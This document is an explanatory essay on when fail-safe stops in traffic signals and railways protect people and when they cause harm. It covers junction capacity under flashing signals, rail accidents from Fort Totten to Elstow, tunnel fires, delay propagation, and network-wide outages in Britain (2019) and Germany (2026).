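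Watson searched 42,729 typed police reports of crashes at signals in Georgia in 2006 and confirmed 65 that happened while a malfunctioning signal was in yellow-red or all-red flash. Of these, 73.8 per cent were right-angle crashes, compared with 49.3 per cent of crashes at junctions with stop signs. Yellow-red flash accounted for 57 of the 65, but this does not show which flash pattern is safer, because nobody knew how many of the state's signals used each one.

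Watson also estimated that signals in malfunction flash had about seven times as many crashes as their share of time would predict. This assumes that the average signal spends two hours a year in malfunction flash, a figure based on how quickly agencies said they made repairs. If the true average were 14.9 hours, the excess would disappear. Watson thinks an average that high is unlikely, but storms can cause both malfunctions and crashes, which would also inflate the ratio. Malfunction flash is probably riskier than normal operation, but nobody has measured by how much.

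The evidence on blackouts conflicts. In autumn 2019, California utilities cut power during windy weather to prevent wildfires. Harding, Tarr and colleagues (2025), in *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes*, compared daily crash rates in all 58 counties over 77 days. On the days when a county had the most customers without power, its crash rate was 7 per cent lower than on days without a shutoff, although the researchers had expected an increase.

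This does not mean that dark signals are safe. The utilities had warned people in advance, and many may have stayed at home. The study counted crashes across whole counties, not only at dark junctions. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for miles driven on freeways. Backup batteries, which often last four to eight hours, may have kept some signals working.

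Reported outcomes from unplanned blackouts look worse. The Austin Monitor reported that crashes in Austin were three times the previous year's level in the days immediately after the ice storm, but the roads were icy at first. Zhang, in *Traffic crashes, injuries at stoplights spiked in Houston area after Hurricane Beryl*, found that twelve people were severely injured at traffic lights in the week after the storm, when many signals were dark or blinking.

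Harding and colleagues also cite a review of more than 26,000 crash reports from signalled junctions in Ohio, which found only 17 in which a dark signal was a possible cause. That is about 0.065 per cent of the total, and 0.065 per cent of a year is 5.7 hours. If the average signal was dark for less than 5.7 hours a year, crashes were more frequent per hour when signals were dark than when they were working, and the low total would simply reflect how rarely signals lose power.

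### How a flashing signal blocks the next junction

Flashing also reduces the number of cars that can get through. Take a crossroads with one lane on each approach and assume that nobody turns. The signal repeats every 90 seconds, with 50 seconds of usable green for the main road and 30 for the side road. The remaining ten seconds are lost in the changes. If a queue releases one car every two seconds,

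capacity of an approach = (3,600 ÷ 2) × green time ÷ cycle time

which gives 1,000 cars an hour on each main-road approach and 600 on each side-road approach.

Suppose that under all-red flash, two cars from opposite directions cross together, then two from the other road, and each pair takes 4.5 seconds. Each approach then releases one car every nine seconds, or 400 an hour.

Under yellow-red flash, the main road keeps moving and the side road depends on gaps. If main-road cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second, a standard estimate is

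side-road capacity = q × e^(−q × g) ÷ (1 − e^(−q × f))

where g is the shortest gap a driver will accept and f is the extra time that each following car needs to use the same gap. With 1,600 main-road cars an hour in both directions together, a g of 6.5 seconds and an f of 4 seconds, about 107 cars an hour can leave each side-road approach.

| Cars per hour on each approach | Main road | Side road |
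|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 800 | 450 |
| Capacity with the signal working | 1,000 | 600 |
| Capacity in all-red flash | 400 | 400 |
| Capacity in yellow-red flash | 1,800 | 107 |

The working signal can handle all this traffic. In all-red flash, the queue on each main-road approach grows by 400 cars an hour, or almost seven a minute. If the next junction is 350 metres back and each waiting car takes up seven metres, the 50-car space between them fills in about seven and a half minutes. If drivers then enter the next junction without room to leave it, they block the cross traffic there too, and the first signal's safe state has started a cascade even though the second signal is still working.

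Yellow-red flash moves the queue to the side road, where it would cover the same distance in about nine minutes. Drivers who have waited that long may also accept shorter gaps in traffic. In simulations reviewed by Watson, yellow-red flash usually caused the least delay and all-red the most, but yellow-red worked best where the main road carried more than three times as much traffic as the side road. In this example the ratio is less than two to one. The advantage also shrinks if main-road drivers stop at the yellow, as they did in Atlanta.

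After two hours of all-red flash, 800 cars would be waiting on each main-road approach, in a line 5.6 kilometres long. Once repaired, the signal can let through only 200 more cars an hour than arrive, so the queue would take another four hours to clear. In practice, many drivers would take another route, which moves some of the traffic to other junctions.

A city can contain a single failure of this kind. A police officer can direct traffic at the faulty signal, and an area-wide controller can shorten the green lights that feed the queue if its link to the neighbouring signals still works. Neither remedy is enough when a storm darkens 118 junctions. Hillsborough County in Florida has installed solar-powered beacons that flash red when its signals fail, at a cost of $20,000 to $30,000 each, according to the Austin Monitor. At that price, beacons for 118 junctions would cost between $2.4 million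 and $3.5 million. They would show drivers that they had to stop, but each junction would still handle only as much traffic as an all-way stop.

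## When does stopping fail to prevent harm?

A stop protects people only if something detects the failure, the vehicle comes to rest, nothing runs into it, and the people on board can wait safely where it stands. Each condition has failed on a railway with fatal results. Even when all four hold, the loss of service can lead people to travel in more dangerous ways.

### An undetected train in Washington

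On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed the driver of the moving train and eight passengers, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital. The moving train was following commands to run at up to 55 mph (89 km/h), which the control system sent because the track circuit ahead indicated an empty line.

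Metro's track circuits use an audio-frequency signal, rather than a steady current, which a transmitter sends through the rails to a receiver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the electronics at Fort Totten had begun to oscillate, generating an unwanted signal of their own. This signal reached the receiver through the equipment racks rather than the rails, and it was similar enough to the real one to keep the relay energised with a train on the track.

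Track circuits are fail-safe against losing energy, but this fault added energy, and the design had no defence against that.

Five days before the accident, a crew had replaced a component of this circuit, and afterwards it no longer detected trains properly. The system sends speed commands only to sections it detects as occupied, and a train that receives no command brakes to a stop. Most trains were moving fast enough to coast through the faulty section, and the system detected them again in the next one. The driver of the train that was hit was running it manually, more slowly than the automatic trains, so the fail-safe braking stopped it inside the faulty section, where nothing protected it.

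Metro had missed warnings. Its control centre software raised thousands of alarms about faulty track circuits every week, and staff had grown used to them. In 2005, drivers near Rosslyn station narrowly avoided a collision after a track circuit failed to detect a train. Engineers then devised a test that could reveal the fault, but Metro never put it into general use. The NTSB named Metro's failure to use the test as part of the probable cause.

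The NTSB recommended a check that does not depend on any single circuit. A train cannot leave one section without entering the next, so software that tracks each train can raise an alert and slow the others when a train disappears from its tracking. Meanwhile, Metro switched all its trains to manual driving.

Software can also lose a speed restriction without any visible sign. *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how a radio-based signalling system in Wales stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to trains one morning in October 2017. Four trains ran without them, and one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people on the crossing enough warning. No accident resulted. The onboard equipment did not slow the trains because it enforces only the restrictions it receives.

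### Brakes applied, but still moving

On the evening of 21 October 2024, two passenger trains collided head-on on a single-track line near Talerddig in mid Wales. The westbound train should have stopped in a passing loop, a short stretch of double track, to let the other train pass, but it ran through the loop with its brakes on and continued for 1,080 metres beyond its intended stopping point. According to RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026), it was travelling at about 39 km/h when it hit the eastbound train, which was moving at about 11 km/h. The collision killed one passenger and seriously injured four people.

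The brakes could not stop the train because its wheels had too little grip. A train can brake only as hard as the friction between wheel and rail allows, and fallen leaves and moisture reduce this sharply in autumn. If adhesion is the braking force that the rails can support, as a fraction of the train's weight, then

greatest deceleration = 9.81 × (adhesion − downhill gradient)

in metres per second, every second. RAIB's profile of the line around Talerddig includes slopes of 1 in 56, on which gravity pulls a train forward with about 1.8 per cent of its weight. For a train at 60 km/h, the formula gives these stopping distances:

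| Adhesion | Level track | Downhill at 1 in 56 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (ordinary damp rail) | 140 m | 170 m |
| 0.03 (low) | 470 m | 1,170 m |
| 0.015 (exceptionally low) | 940 m | Does not stop |

These values are illustrative, not RAIB's measurements, but they correspond to what happened. RAIB found that adhesion was low on the approach to the loop, though not unusually so for October, and exceptionally low on the steep descent beyond it. The train did not slow down on that descent.

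Trains carry sand to deal with slippery rails. The westbound train had two systems for dropping sand in front of its wheels, but neither dropped any. The automatic system probably had electrical faults in its control circuit, and the driver did not switch on the manual one. Lancefield reports in *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system* that the driver told investigators this had "not occurred to them". RAIB concluded that working sanders could have prevented the accident. It also named a third factor, the train's approach speed, which required harder braking than the rails could support.

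The operator, Transport for Wales, had been checking the automatic sanders by pressing a test button and watching sand come out. But the button could release sand even when faults elsewhere in the circuit would stop them from working during braking. Toronto's test of conflict monitors has a similar weakness, since a monitor with faulty voltage thresholds may still pass.

The line uses the European train control system, which can command the brakes but cannot give the wheels more grip. RAIB found that the safety case for the signalling assumed a predictable braking rate, whatever the state of the rails. Because the system supervises trains continuously, engineers had also allowed smaller safety margins than on a line with ordinary signals. This made the sanders more important, but RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies directly involved had recognised this. RAIB calls the mismatch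 a possible underlying factor, one of its weaker terms.

Nothing beyond the loop could have stopped a train that overran. On other lines, engineers may keep a length of track clear beyond where trains should stop, or set the points to divert a runaway train. RAIB has recommended that Network Rail, which owns the track, review how it assesses the risk of overruns and improve protection against them in future train control software.

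The eastbound train, meanwhile, was moving under a valid movement authority. An emergency call from the other driver or an instruction from the signaller could have stopped it. RAIB says this would not have prevented the collision but would have reduced its energy. The energy available to crush the trains is proportional to the square of their closing speed, so reducing the speed from 50 to 39 km/h would have cut that energy by about 39 per cent.

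On 6 June 2026, a commuter train passed a red signal at Khandallah in Wellington, New Zealand, and hit a concrete stop block at 33 km/h. According to News Wire's *Khandallah train crash interim report, red signal passed and brake trip failed* (2026), a mechanical backup beside the track should have tripped the train's brakes but did not engage. The emergency brake came on in the same second as the train passed the signal, but there was not enough track left to stop. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission has not yet explained any of this, and its final report may be a year or more away.

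### Struck from behind at Elstow

A train that stops as intended still depends on the drivers behind it to stop. At about 17:13 on 19 June 2026, a train from Corby to London ran into the back of a stationary train from Nottingham near Elstow, south of Bedford. The collision derailed both trains, killed the driver of the Corby train and injured more than 160 of the estimated 257 people on board. Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026) reports that 102 people needed hospital treatment.

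The Nottingham train had stopped because of a false alarm. Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn in the cab as a train approaches a yellow or red signal. If the driver does not press a button within a few seconds, the system applies the emergency brake. Turner (2026) reports in *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* that the Nottingham train received this warning at a green signal and then braked to a stop. In the following weeks, another train received a false warning at the same signal.

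According to RAIB's interim findings, reported in Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*, the stationary train occupied its section of track, so the signal behind it turned red. Video from the front of the Corby train confirms that this signal was correctly showing red as the train approached and passed it.

| Point in the journey | Speed of the Corby train |
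|---|---|
| Passing the red signal | 58 mph (93 km/h), accelerating |
| Driver first brakes, about 10 seconds before the collision | 76 mph (122 km/h) |
| Collision | About 50 mph (80 km/h) |

The Corby train had already passed two yellow signals, according to Gordons LLP. In June, Vibe 107.6's *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100 passed red signal* reported that RAIB could not yet say what the warning system had indicated to the driver. By October, RAIB had established that the driver acknowledged an automatic warning at the red signal, according to Turner.

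RAIB is still investigating why the train passed the red signal and whether the warning equipment worked as intended. It has not blamed the driver or the equipment. An acknowledgement proves only that someone pressed the button. The horn sounds the same for yellow and red signals, and once the driver has pressed the button, AWS leaves the braking to the driver.

An automatic brake at the red signal would probably have prevented the collision, although this is an estimate from the published speeds, not an RAIB finding. The Corby train slowed from 122 to 80 km/h in ten seconds, a deceleration of about 1.2 m/s², and covered about 280 metres as it did so. At the same rate, a train passing the signal at 93 km/h would stop in about 290 metres. The stationary train must have been much further away than that, because the Corby train first accelerated from 93 to 122 km/h after the signal and then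 braked for 280 metres. Even with the quick acceleration of a metro train, that would take more than 500 metres.

Britain fitted its Train Protection and Warning System, which applies the brakes at red signals, mainly at places such as junctions, where trains on different routes could collide. The train kept accelerating past this signal, whatever equipment the signal had.

The false alarm that stopped the Nottingham train was a right-side failure. Railways usually measure the effect of such failures in minutes of delay, but each one also leaves a train where other drivers do not expect it, protected only by the signals behind it. The risk from any single stop is tiny, but the total risk grows with the number of false alarms. Cutting false alarms makes a railway slightly safer as well as more punctual, provided the equipment still detects real dangers.

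### Stopping in a fire

Early on 6 November 1972, a fire broke out in the dining car of the *Kitaguni*, a Japanese night express, as it ran through the Hokuriku Tunnel. Japanese National Railways instructed its crews to stop at once if a train caught fire. This was sensible on open track, where passengers could climb down and walk away. The crew stopped the *Kitaguni* roughly five kilometres into the tunnel, which was almost 14 kilometres long.

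The crew tried to put out the fire and then to uncouple the burning carriage and pull the rest of the train clear. Before they could finish, the overhead line lost power, and the electric locomotive could not move. Smoke filled the tunnel, and the fire killed 30 people and injured more than 700. At 60 km/h, the train could have reached the far end in about nine minutes.

In 1969, another express had caught fire in the same tunnel, and its crew broke the rule by driving out before they stopped. Firefighters put out the fire and everyone survived, but the railway disciplined the crew. After the 1972 fire, it withdrew the punishment. It also set fire to moving trains in trials, which showed that a burning train could usually keep running long enough to leave a tunnel. The railway then changed its rule so that a train on fire in a tunnel should keep going until it is outside.

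European rules now require trains built for lines with tunnels to be fail-operational during a fire, so that they can leave a tunnel before stopping. They must be able to keep running at 80 km/h with a fire on board for four minutes if the tunnels are short and for 15 minutes if they are long. At that speed, a train covers 20 kilometres in 15 minutes, enough to clear the whole Hokuriku Tunnel. On many trains, the driver can also override a passenger's emergency brake until the train reaches a better place to stop.

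Another safety rule can still require the train to stop. When a lorry shuttle caught fire in the Channel Tunnel in November 1996, the driver meant to continue to the exit, as the procedure required. Then a warning light indicated that equipment on a wagon might derail the train, which required him to stop. The train halted in the tunnel in thick smoke and lost power soon afterwards. All 34 people on board escaped, helped by a separate service tunnel that supplied clean air. Each procedure made sense for its own hazard, but nobody had adequately worked out which should take priority when both applied.

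On 18 February 2003, a man set fire to a metro train standing at Jungangno station in Daegu, South Korea. The control centre knew there was smoke at the station, but told the driver of a train coming the other way to proceed with caution. About four minutes after the fire began, this second train stopped alongside the burning one. The power then went off, by most accounts because a fire detector had shut it down automatically, and the second train could not leave.

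Cutting the power protects firefighters and escaping passengers from electrocution, but in Daegu it also left a full train stuck beside a fire. The driver kept the doors closed against the smoke, spent several minutes trying to restart the train and asking for instructions, then fled with the control key. Removing the key disabled the doors. The fire killed 192 people, 79 of them inside that train.

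Stopping the second train one station earlier would have saved the people on it. Once the train was beside the fire, it needed to keep moving. The control centre could have distinguished between these situations because it knew where the smoke was, but an automatic power cut also stops trains that still need power to escape. South Korea afterwards replaced the flammable seats and linings that had let the fire spread quickly and tightened its fire standards for trains, which gives passengers more time wherever a train stops.

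### Stranded passengers and diverted travellers

Passengers may also put themselves in danger by leaving a stopped train. On 2 March 2018, during snow and severe cold, ice on the electrified third rail stopped a train near Lewisham in south-east London. The signals correctly held several crowded trains behind it. The wait lasted hours, and some passengers had no toilet and little idea of what was happening. Dozens forced open the doors and climbed down beside a rail that could carry 750 volts.

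Nobody was seriously injured, but the railway then had to cut the power and stop other trains to protect the people on the track. This delayed the rescue of everyone else, and as conditions on the other trains got worse, more passengers climbed out. Each response was right on its own, but together they prolonged the emergency. Britain faced a similar risk in August 2019, when a power disturbance stranded trains around London.

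A stopped train is in a safe state only as long as its passengers are willing to stay on board. That time depends on heat, crowding, toilets and announcements, none of which are part of the signalling system. Railways can extend it by keeping passengers informed, and can shorten the wait by moving trains slowly to a platform instead of leaving them in place until the fault is repaired.

The indirect harm can also fall on people who never board a train. On 17 October 2000, a rail shattered under an express at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring more than 70. Cracks had spread from the surface of the rail, and the track operator, Railtrack, did not know how many other rails had similar damage. Within weeks, it imposed more than 1,200 emergency speed restrictions, some as low as 20 mph, which put the railway into degraded mode on a national scale. Journey times on some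 routes doubled, and many passengers stopped travelling by train for months.

Some rail passengers drove instead, which is more dangerous. National statistics allow a rough upper bound on the deaths this could have caused. British trains carried 38.5 billion passenger-kilometres in the year to March 2000, about 6 per cent more than the year before. With the same growth, they would have carried about 40.8 billion the following year, but they carried 38.2 billion, about 2.6 billion fewer.

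In 2000, 3,409 people died on British roads, and people travelled about 640 billion kilometres by car, van and taxi. Suppose that every missing rail journey became a car journey of the same length, and that car travel accounted for every road death, including those of motorcyclists and pedestrians. Then

extra deaths = 2.6 × (3,409 ÷ 640) ≈ 14

Given the assumed growth, this is an upper bound for the period to March 2001, because many people stayed at home or took a coach or plane instead of driving. Counting only deaths of people in cars would roughly halve the rate, and if half the missing travel also never took place, the result would be three or four deaths.

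That estimate of extra road deaths is about equal to the number of people the derailment killed. Nobody could confirm it from the road statistics, because total deaths rose by 41 the following year for many reasons. Nobody knows how many derailments the speed restrictions prevented, either. Railtrack had good reason to be cautious, but restricting speed on a sound rail had no benefit and still led some passengers to travel by road. Better knowledge of which rails were cracked would have reduced the risk of both derailments and road deaths.

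### How common are these accidents?

These cases span five countries and more than half a century, and most railways have become much safer over that time. In Britain, RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) says that the railway has become safer since 2005 "by virtually all significant measures". Across Europe, statistical work by Andrew Evans of Imperial College London indicates that fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by about 5 per cent a year from 1990, to roughly one per billion train-kilometres by the late 2010s.

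Lancefield calls Talerddig Britain's first fatal crash involving multiple trains in more than 25 years. That leaves out Great Heck in February 2001, where a passenger train hit a Land Rover on the line, derailed and struck a freight train. Counting from Great Heck to Elstow, seven collisions and derailments killed people aboard main-line trains:

| Accident | How it began | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
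| Great Heck, 2001 | Road vehicle on the line | 10 |
| Potters Bar, 2002 | Defective points | 7 |
| Ufton Nervet, 2004 | Car on a level crossing | 7 |
| Grayrigg, 2007 | Defective points | 1 |
| Carmont, 2020 | Stones washed onto the track | 3 |
| Talerddig, 2024 | Train unable to stop on slippery rails | 1 |
| Elstow, 2026 | Red signal passed behind a stopped train | 1 |

The total is 30 deaths in about 25 years, including two people who were not on the trains. About as many people die on British roads in a typical week, although people travel roughly ten times as far by road as by rail. Only Talerddig and Elstow involved a stop that failed to protect people, and they account for two of the 30 deaths.

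None of the seven began with a signal wrongly showing a clear line. The last fatal collision between main-line trains in Britain with that cause was Clapham Junction in 1988, where a loose wire left over from rewiring work kept a signal from turning red and 35 people died. British trains have since run roughly 18 billion kilometres. If such accidents happen at random, none in that distance implies with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below

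3 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.17 per billion train-kilometres

Wrong-side failures themselves are more common, because most happen when no other train is near enough to hit. The missing speed restrictions in Wales in 2017 were one example. RAIB's *Report 11/2023* (2023) covers an incident in October 2022, when two trains ended up in the same signal section at South Wingfield in Derbyshire. RAIB is also examining a wrong-side failure of the European train control system near Welshpool on 15 September 2026.

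Tunnel fires are rarer still, but they can kill far more people because a train that stops in the wrong place exposes everyone on board to the same smoke. The Daegu fire killed more than six times as many people as those seven British accidents combined.

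## How do safe stops spread across a whole rail network?

A safe stop on one line can delay trains that never go near it. A stopped train blocks the trains behind it, and a shared trigger, such as a disturbance in the electricity supply, can stop many trains at once. A stopped train may also need a signaller or a technician before it can move again, so a railway with more stopped trains than available staff recovers slowly.

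On 9 August 2019, all of this happened around London after the supply frequency dropped for 33 seconds.

### One blocked line, sixty late trains

Take a line that carries 20 trains an hour, or one every three minutes. It can carry at most 24, or one every two and a half minutes. If a failed train blocks the line for 30 minutes, then

trains queued = 20 × 0.5 = 10

time to clear the queue = 10 ÷ (24 − 20) = 2.5 hours

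New trains keep joining the queue, so it clears slowly, as it does at a repaired traffic signal. The queue is gone three hours after the blockage began, but by then 60 trains have been late.

A simple model shows how the delay passes from train to train. The timetable gives each train half a minute of slack, which is the difference between the three minutes scheduled and the two and a half it needs. If the first train is 30 minutes late, the next is 29.5 minutes late, the one after that 29, and so on. Added together,

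total delay ≈ initial delay² ÷ (2 × slack per train) = 30² ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 900 minutes

On this line, total delay grows with the square of the initial delay, so a ten-minute blockage causes about 100 minutes of delay in total, and a one-hour blockage causes 3,600.

The result also depends heavily on how full the line is. These are the figures for a 30-minute blockage on a line that can carry 24 trains an hour:

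| Trains per hour | Trains queued | Time to clear | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1 hour | 360 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 hours | 900 minutes |
| 22 | 11 | 5.5 hours | 1,980 minutes |

Going from 20 trains an hour to 22 adds only one train to the queue but more than doubles the total delay.

Controllers can shorten the recovery by cancelling trains. If they cancel five trains by running only 16 an hour after the blockage, the queue of ten clears in 75 minutes instead of 150. Delay minutes alone therefore understate a disruption, because a cancelled train usually adds nothing to the total, although its passengers may be very late.

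The queue also takes up space. With signals every 1,100 metres, as in the earlier braking example, ten waiting trains stretch back about ten kilometres. If that stretch includes a junction, a waiting train may block it for trains on other routes. Signallers can avoid this by holding trains before the junction, if they act early enough.

Delays spread to other lines as well, because trains and crews have further trips to make. A network model handles this by applying one rule to every departure. A train leaves at the latest of these times:

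- its timetabled departure
- its own arrival, plus the shortest possible stop
- the departure of the train ahead, plus the minimum interval
- the arrival of its driver or a connecting train, plus the time needed to change.

Suppose a train reaches its terminus 30 minutes late, and the timetable allows 10 spare minutes at each end of the line. Its return trip leaves 20 minutes late, the next trip leaves 10 minutes late, and the one after that leaves on time. The late return trip may also hold up trains running in the opposite direction. If the train had been only 8 minutes late, the delay would have ended at the terminus.

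Small delays therefore tend to die out, while large ones spread until they have used up enough slack. Germany seems to have little slack left. Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, found that delays had risen continuously over four years. There was a large increase in delays recorded as *Zugfolge* (train sequence), in which one train holds up another. The figures cover all original causes, so they do not show how much of the increase began with safe stops.

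### Thirty-three seconds of low frequency

Many British main lines power trains with alternating current from overhead wires at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz), the same frequency as the national grid. At about 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, several generators disconnected from the grid at almost the same time, probably after a lightning strike, and the frequency fell everywhere.

According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), the grid frequency fell to a low of 48.8 Hz after 16 seconds. It stayed below 49.0 Hz for about 33 seconds and returned to normal within a few minutes. The railway kept traction power throughout in almost all areas.

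Most trains kept running. The European standard for traction supplies sets a lower limit of 47 Hz, but under a note in it, trains may reduce their performance or disconnect their motors below 49 Hz. Siemens had programmed its Class 700 and Class 717 trains to use the 49 Hz limit. Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR), which runs commuter services through and around London, operated both types. Within 200 milliseconds of the frequency falling below 49 Hz, 29 of these trains shut down the converters that feed their motors.

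The shutdown was meant to protect signalling circuits from electrical interference, which the converter can produce when the supply frequency is out of range. Stray signals can stop a track circuit from detecting a train, as happened at Fort Totten. This risk ends when the frequency returns to range. Siemens told the regulator that in the original design, the converters restarted automatically once the frequency rose above 49.5 Hz.

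None of them did that day. The affected trains went into lock-out and had only battery power, which cannot drive the motors. Passengers had emergency lighting and ventilation fans.

### The safety improvement that needed a technician

On trains running version 3.25 of the control software, the driver could clear the lock-out with a battery reset, which restarts the train's software. On trains running version 3.27, a technician had to board the train and connect a laptop to clear it.

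Siemens had made this change to remove a hazard. A battery reset clears many kinds of lock-out, and a driver who wants to get moving may not know which kind has occurred. If the cause is damaged equipment, the reset can restore power to it and start a fire or electrocute someone. Siemens therefore listed the conditions that a reset could make worse, including low supply frequency, and required a technician for all of them.

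This trade-off is reasonable when the fault is on one train, because only that train has to wait for a technician and the railway avoids a possible fire. The Office of Rail and Road notes that most of the conditions on the list arise on individual trains and are unlikely to affect several at once. But supply frequency affects every train on the network, and all trains with the same software respond to it in the same way. The regulator found that each train behaved as designed, but that nobody had explicitly intended the combined result. Siemens seems to have given no weight to the disruption this could cause when it chose the settings.

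Siemens was still installing the new version across the fleet, so seven of the 29 trains had the old software and their drivers could restart them. Had Siemens finished the installation, all 29 would have needed technicians.

Even the seven trains did not restart on their drivers' first attempts. GTR's fleet control centre had to diagnose the problem before it could broadcast instructions over the train radio. For the others, GTR immediately sent out 18 technicians with laptops and called in more over the next hour. Some trains had stopped in places hard to reach.

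The regulator's report gives these figures, some of which conflict:

| | Main text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Trains locked out | 29 | – |
| Restarted by their drivers | 7 | – |
| Needing a technician | 22 | 30 |
| Other trains trapped by them | 2 | – |
| Trains evacuated | 30 | 23 |
| Trains cancelled | 371 | – |
| Trains cancelled for part of their journey | 220 | – |
| Delay | 14,428 minutes | – |

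The main text is more consistent about the lock-outs, since 30 trains cannot have needed a technician if only 29 locked out. The conclusion's figure fits better for evacuations. Drivers restarted seven of the 31 stranded trains, leaving 24, so 23 evacuations is plausible, while 30 would have to include trains that could move again.

GTR counted far more trains. According to RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset*, the company reported that 60 units shut down and 27 recovered, which leaves 33 that needed a technician. Neither source explains the difference. The number of trains waiting for a technician was therefore between 22 and 33, more than the 18 technicians first sent.

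If 18 technicians each need 90 minutes to reach and restart a train, then 18 of 22 stopped trains would be moving after 90 minutes and the last four after three hours. With 33 trains, 15 would still be stopped after the first 90 minutes. Extra technicians shorten the wait, but only if they can reach the trains on a Friday evening when the railway has stopped.

The delay formula shows why the type of lock-out mattered so much. On the line in the earlier example, a ten-minute reset by the driver would cause about 100 minutes of total delay, while a 90-minute visit by a technician would cause 8,100 minutes unless controllers cancelled trains. The Office of Rail and Road also attributes most of the significant delays to the permanent lock-outs.

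### From 31 stranded trains to 591 cancellations

The two trapped trains were a different type, Class 387, and had no faults, but were stuck because of the locked-out trains. Across the network, 591 trains were fully or partly cancelled, about 19 for every train stranded. This is an upper estimate of how far the lock-outs spread, because some cancellations had other causes. For example, trains on the Wirral line near Liverpool lost traction power, and eight rural signalling sites lost their power supply.

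Most of the 371 full cancellations were near the stranded trains, with 283 in the two areas that cover the eastern main lines north from London. Another 74 were in Sussex and Kent, south of London, where most lines use a third rail with direct current, which has no frequency for a train to react to. Many GTR services cross London, so a train stuck in the north could not make its trip in the south. Local power faults probably caused some of the southern cancellations too.

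The regulator says full service returned within 24 hours. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government and industry, says major rail delays continued into Sunday 11 August. In both accounts, the railway took far longer to recover than the electricity supply, which returned to every household and business within 45 minutes.

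The Office of Rail and Road still thought the network had in many ways responded well. It judged the effect, for the area involved, to be much smaller than that of an everyday local incident such as a fallen overhead wire. Most types of train were unaffected, and staff evacuated passengers without incident. The regulator found no breach that would justify enforcement.

Siemens had to update the software on every Class 700 and 717 so that low frequency would no longer cause a permanent lock-out. It also had to check whether every other condition on the list should cause one. The regulator wanted all train operators to look for similar unintended reactions in their own fleets. After the update, a train may still disconnect its motors below 49 Hz, but it no longer needs a visit from a technician afterwards.

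### Germany stops for two hours

Late on 23 June 2026, the railway operator Deutsche Bahn stopped trains throughout Germany because their radio system had failed. ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled* (2026) reports that the network has 33,400 kilometres of line and carries an average of 50,000 trains a day.

The radio system, GSM-R, is a separate mobile phone network for railways. Drivers and signallers use it to talk to each other, and the European train control system uses it to send movement authorities. If it fails, a duplicate system can take over, and there is a further fallback on the public mobile networks.

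The failure began with planned maintenance. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems*, Deutsche Bahn found that technicians had replaced a network switch, a device that passes data between parts of the system. This caused a software fault that should have triggered an automatic error message but did not, so the system did not change over to its duplicate, which was working perfectly.

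Staff then had to switch to the backup by hand. Baden-Württemberg's transport ministry describes this step in its reply to a state parliament motion by Nüssle (2026), in *Bundesweite Einstellung des Schienenverkehrs durch eine GSM-R-Störung*. The rules required staff to rule out a cyberattack first, presumably because an attacker might otherwise reach the backup as well. About 90 minutes passed before they switched over. The federal police initially heard that a faulty update was to blame and that the backup would not start. Later findings contradict the second claim, showing that the backup could run but nothing had triggered it.

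The radio network had two backups to keep it available, but one undetected fault made both useless for an hour and a half. According to Deutsche Bahn, the changeover depended on the failing system reporting a fault. A watchdog would instead treat a missing signal as a failure.

Accounts differ on when the outage began. The ministry dates it from 21:30, while Patzig (2026), in *Wie kann ein "planmäßiger Komponententausch" die Bahn bundesweit lahmlegen?*, puts the start at around 22:00. South China Morning Post's *Trains stopped across Germany over technical glitch* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bahn first announced a problem at about 22:30. Trains began to move again between midnight and 00:30.

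### Why trains may not run without radio

Most German lines have lineside signals, which work without the radio. The interlocking could still keep trains apart, so stopping every train may seem odd.

Signals can warn drivers only of what the signalling equipment detects, which includes other trains but may not include a landslide or a lorry or person on the track. When someone reports one of these, the signaller needs a quick way to stop every train nearby. A motion in the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's state parliament, calls train radio indispensable for emergency messages and for ordering trains to stop quickly.

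The railway's rules therefore require a controlled halt when all communication systems fail. Signallers hold passenger trains at suitable platforms instead of stopping them wherever they are. This is a better safe state than the one in August 2019, when trains lost power between stations and staff had to walk passengers along the track. But reaching it took time. During the communications outage, Deutsche Bahn's chief executive, Evelyn Palla, told the newspaper *Bild* that the company was still trying to get trains into stations so that people could get off.

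The ministry knew of no effects on safety in Baden-Württemberg. The cost was delay, as its figures for the south-west region show:

| Type of train | Trains affected | Total delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 119 | 6,400 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Regional | 357 | 7,197 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Freight | 137 | 13,714 minutes | 100 minutes |

Freight trains made up less than a quarter of the total but accounted for half of the delay. Some stayed parked for longer before they could continue, and according to the motion, the disruption to freight supply chains lasted several days. Nobody could establish how many passengers were affected.

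Operators with their own tracks were also affected if they used Deutsche Bahn's. SWEG, a regional company, lost 1,375 train-kilometres of service. AVG, which runs trams and trains around Karlsruhe, had 45 trips disrupted because it could not use the national tracks. But it could largely keep trains running on sections covered by its own radio.

The radio failure in Germany stopped far more trains than the 2019 power disturbance in Britain, but they could start moving again sooner because fewer separate repairs were needed. South-west Germany alone had 613 delayed trains, compared with 31 stranded trains in Britain. A single changeover restored the radio for all the German trains. In Britain, the supply frequency recovered within minutes, but technicians then had to visit the stranded trains one at a time.

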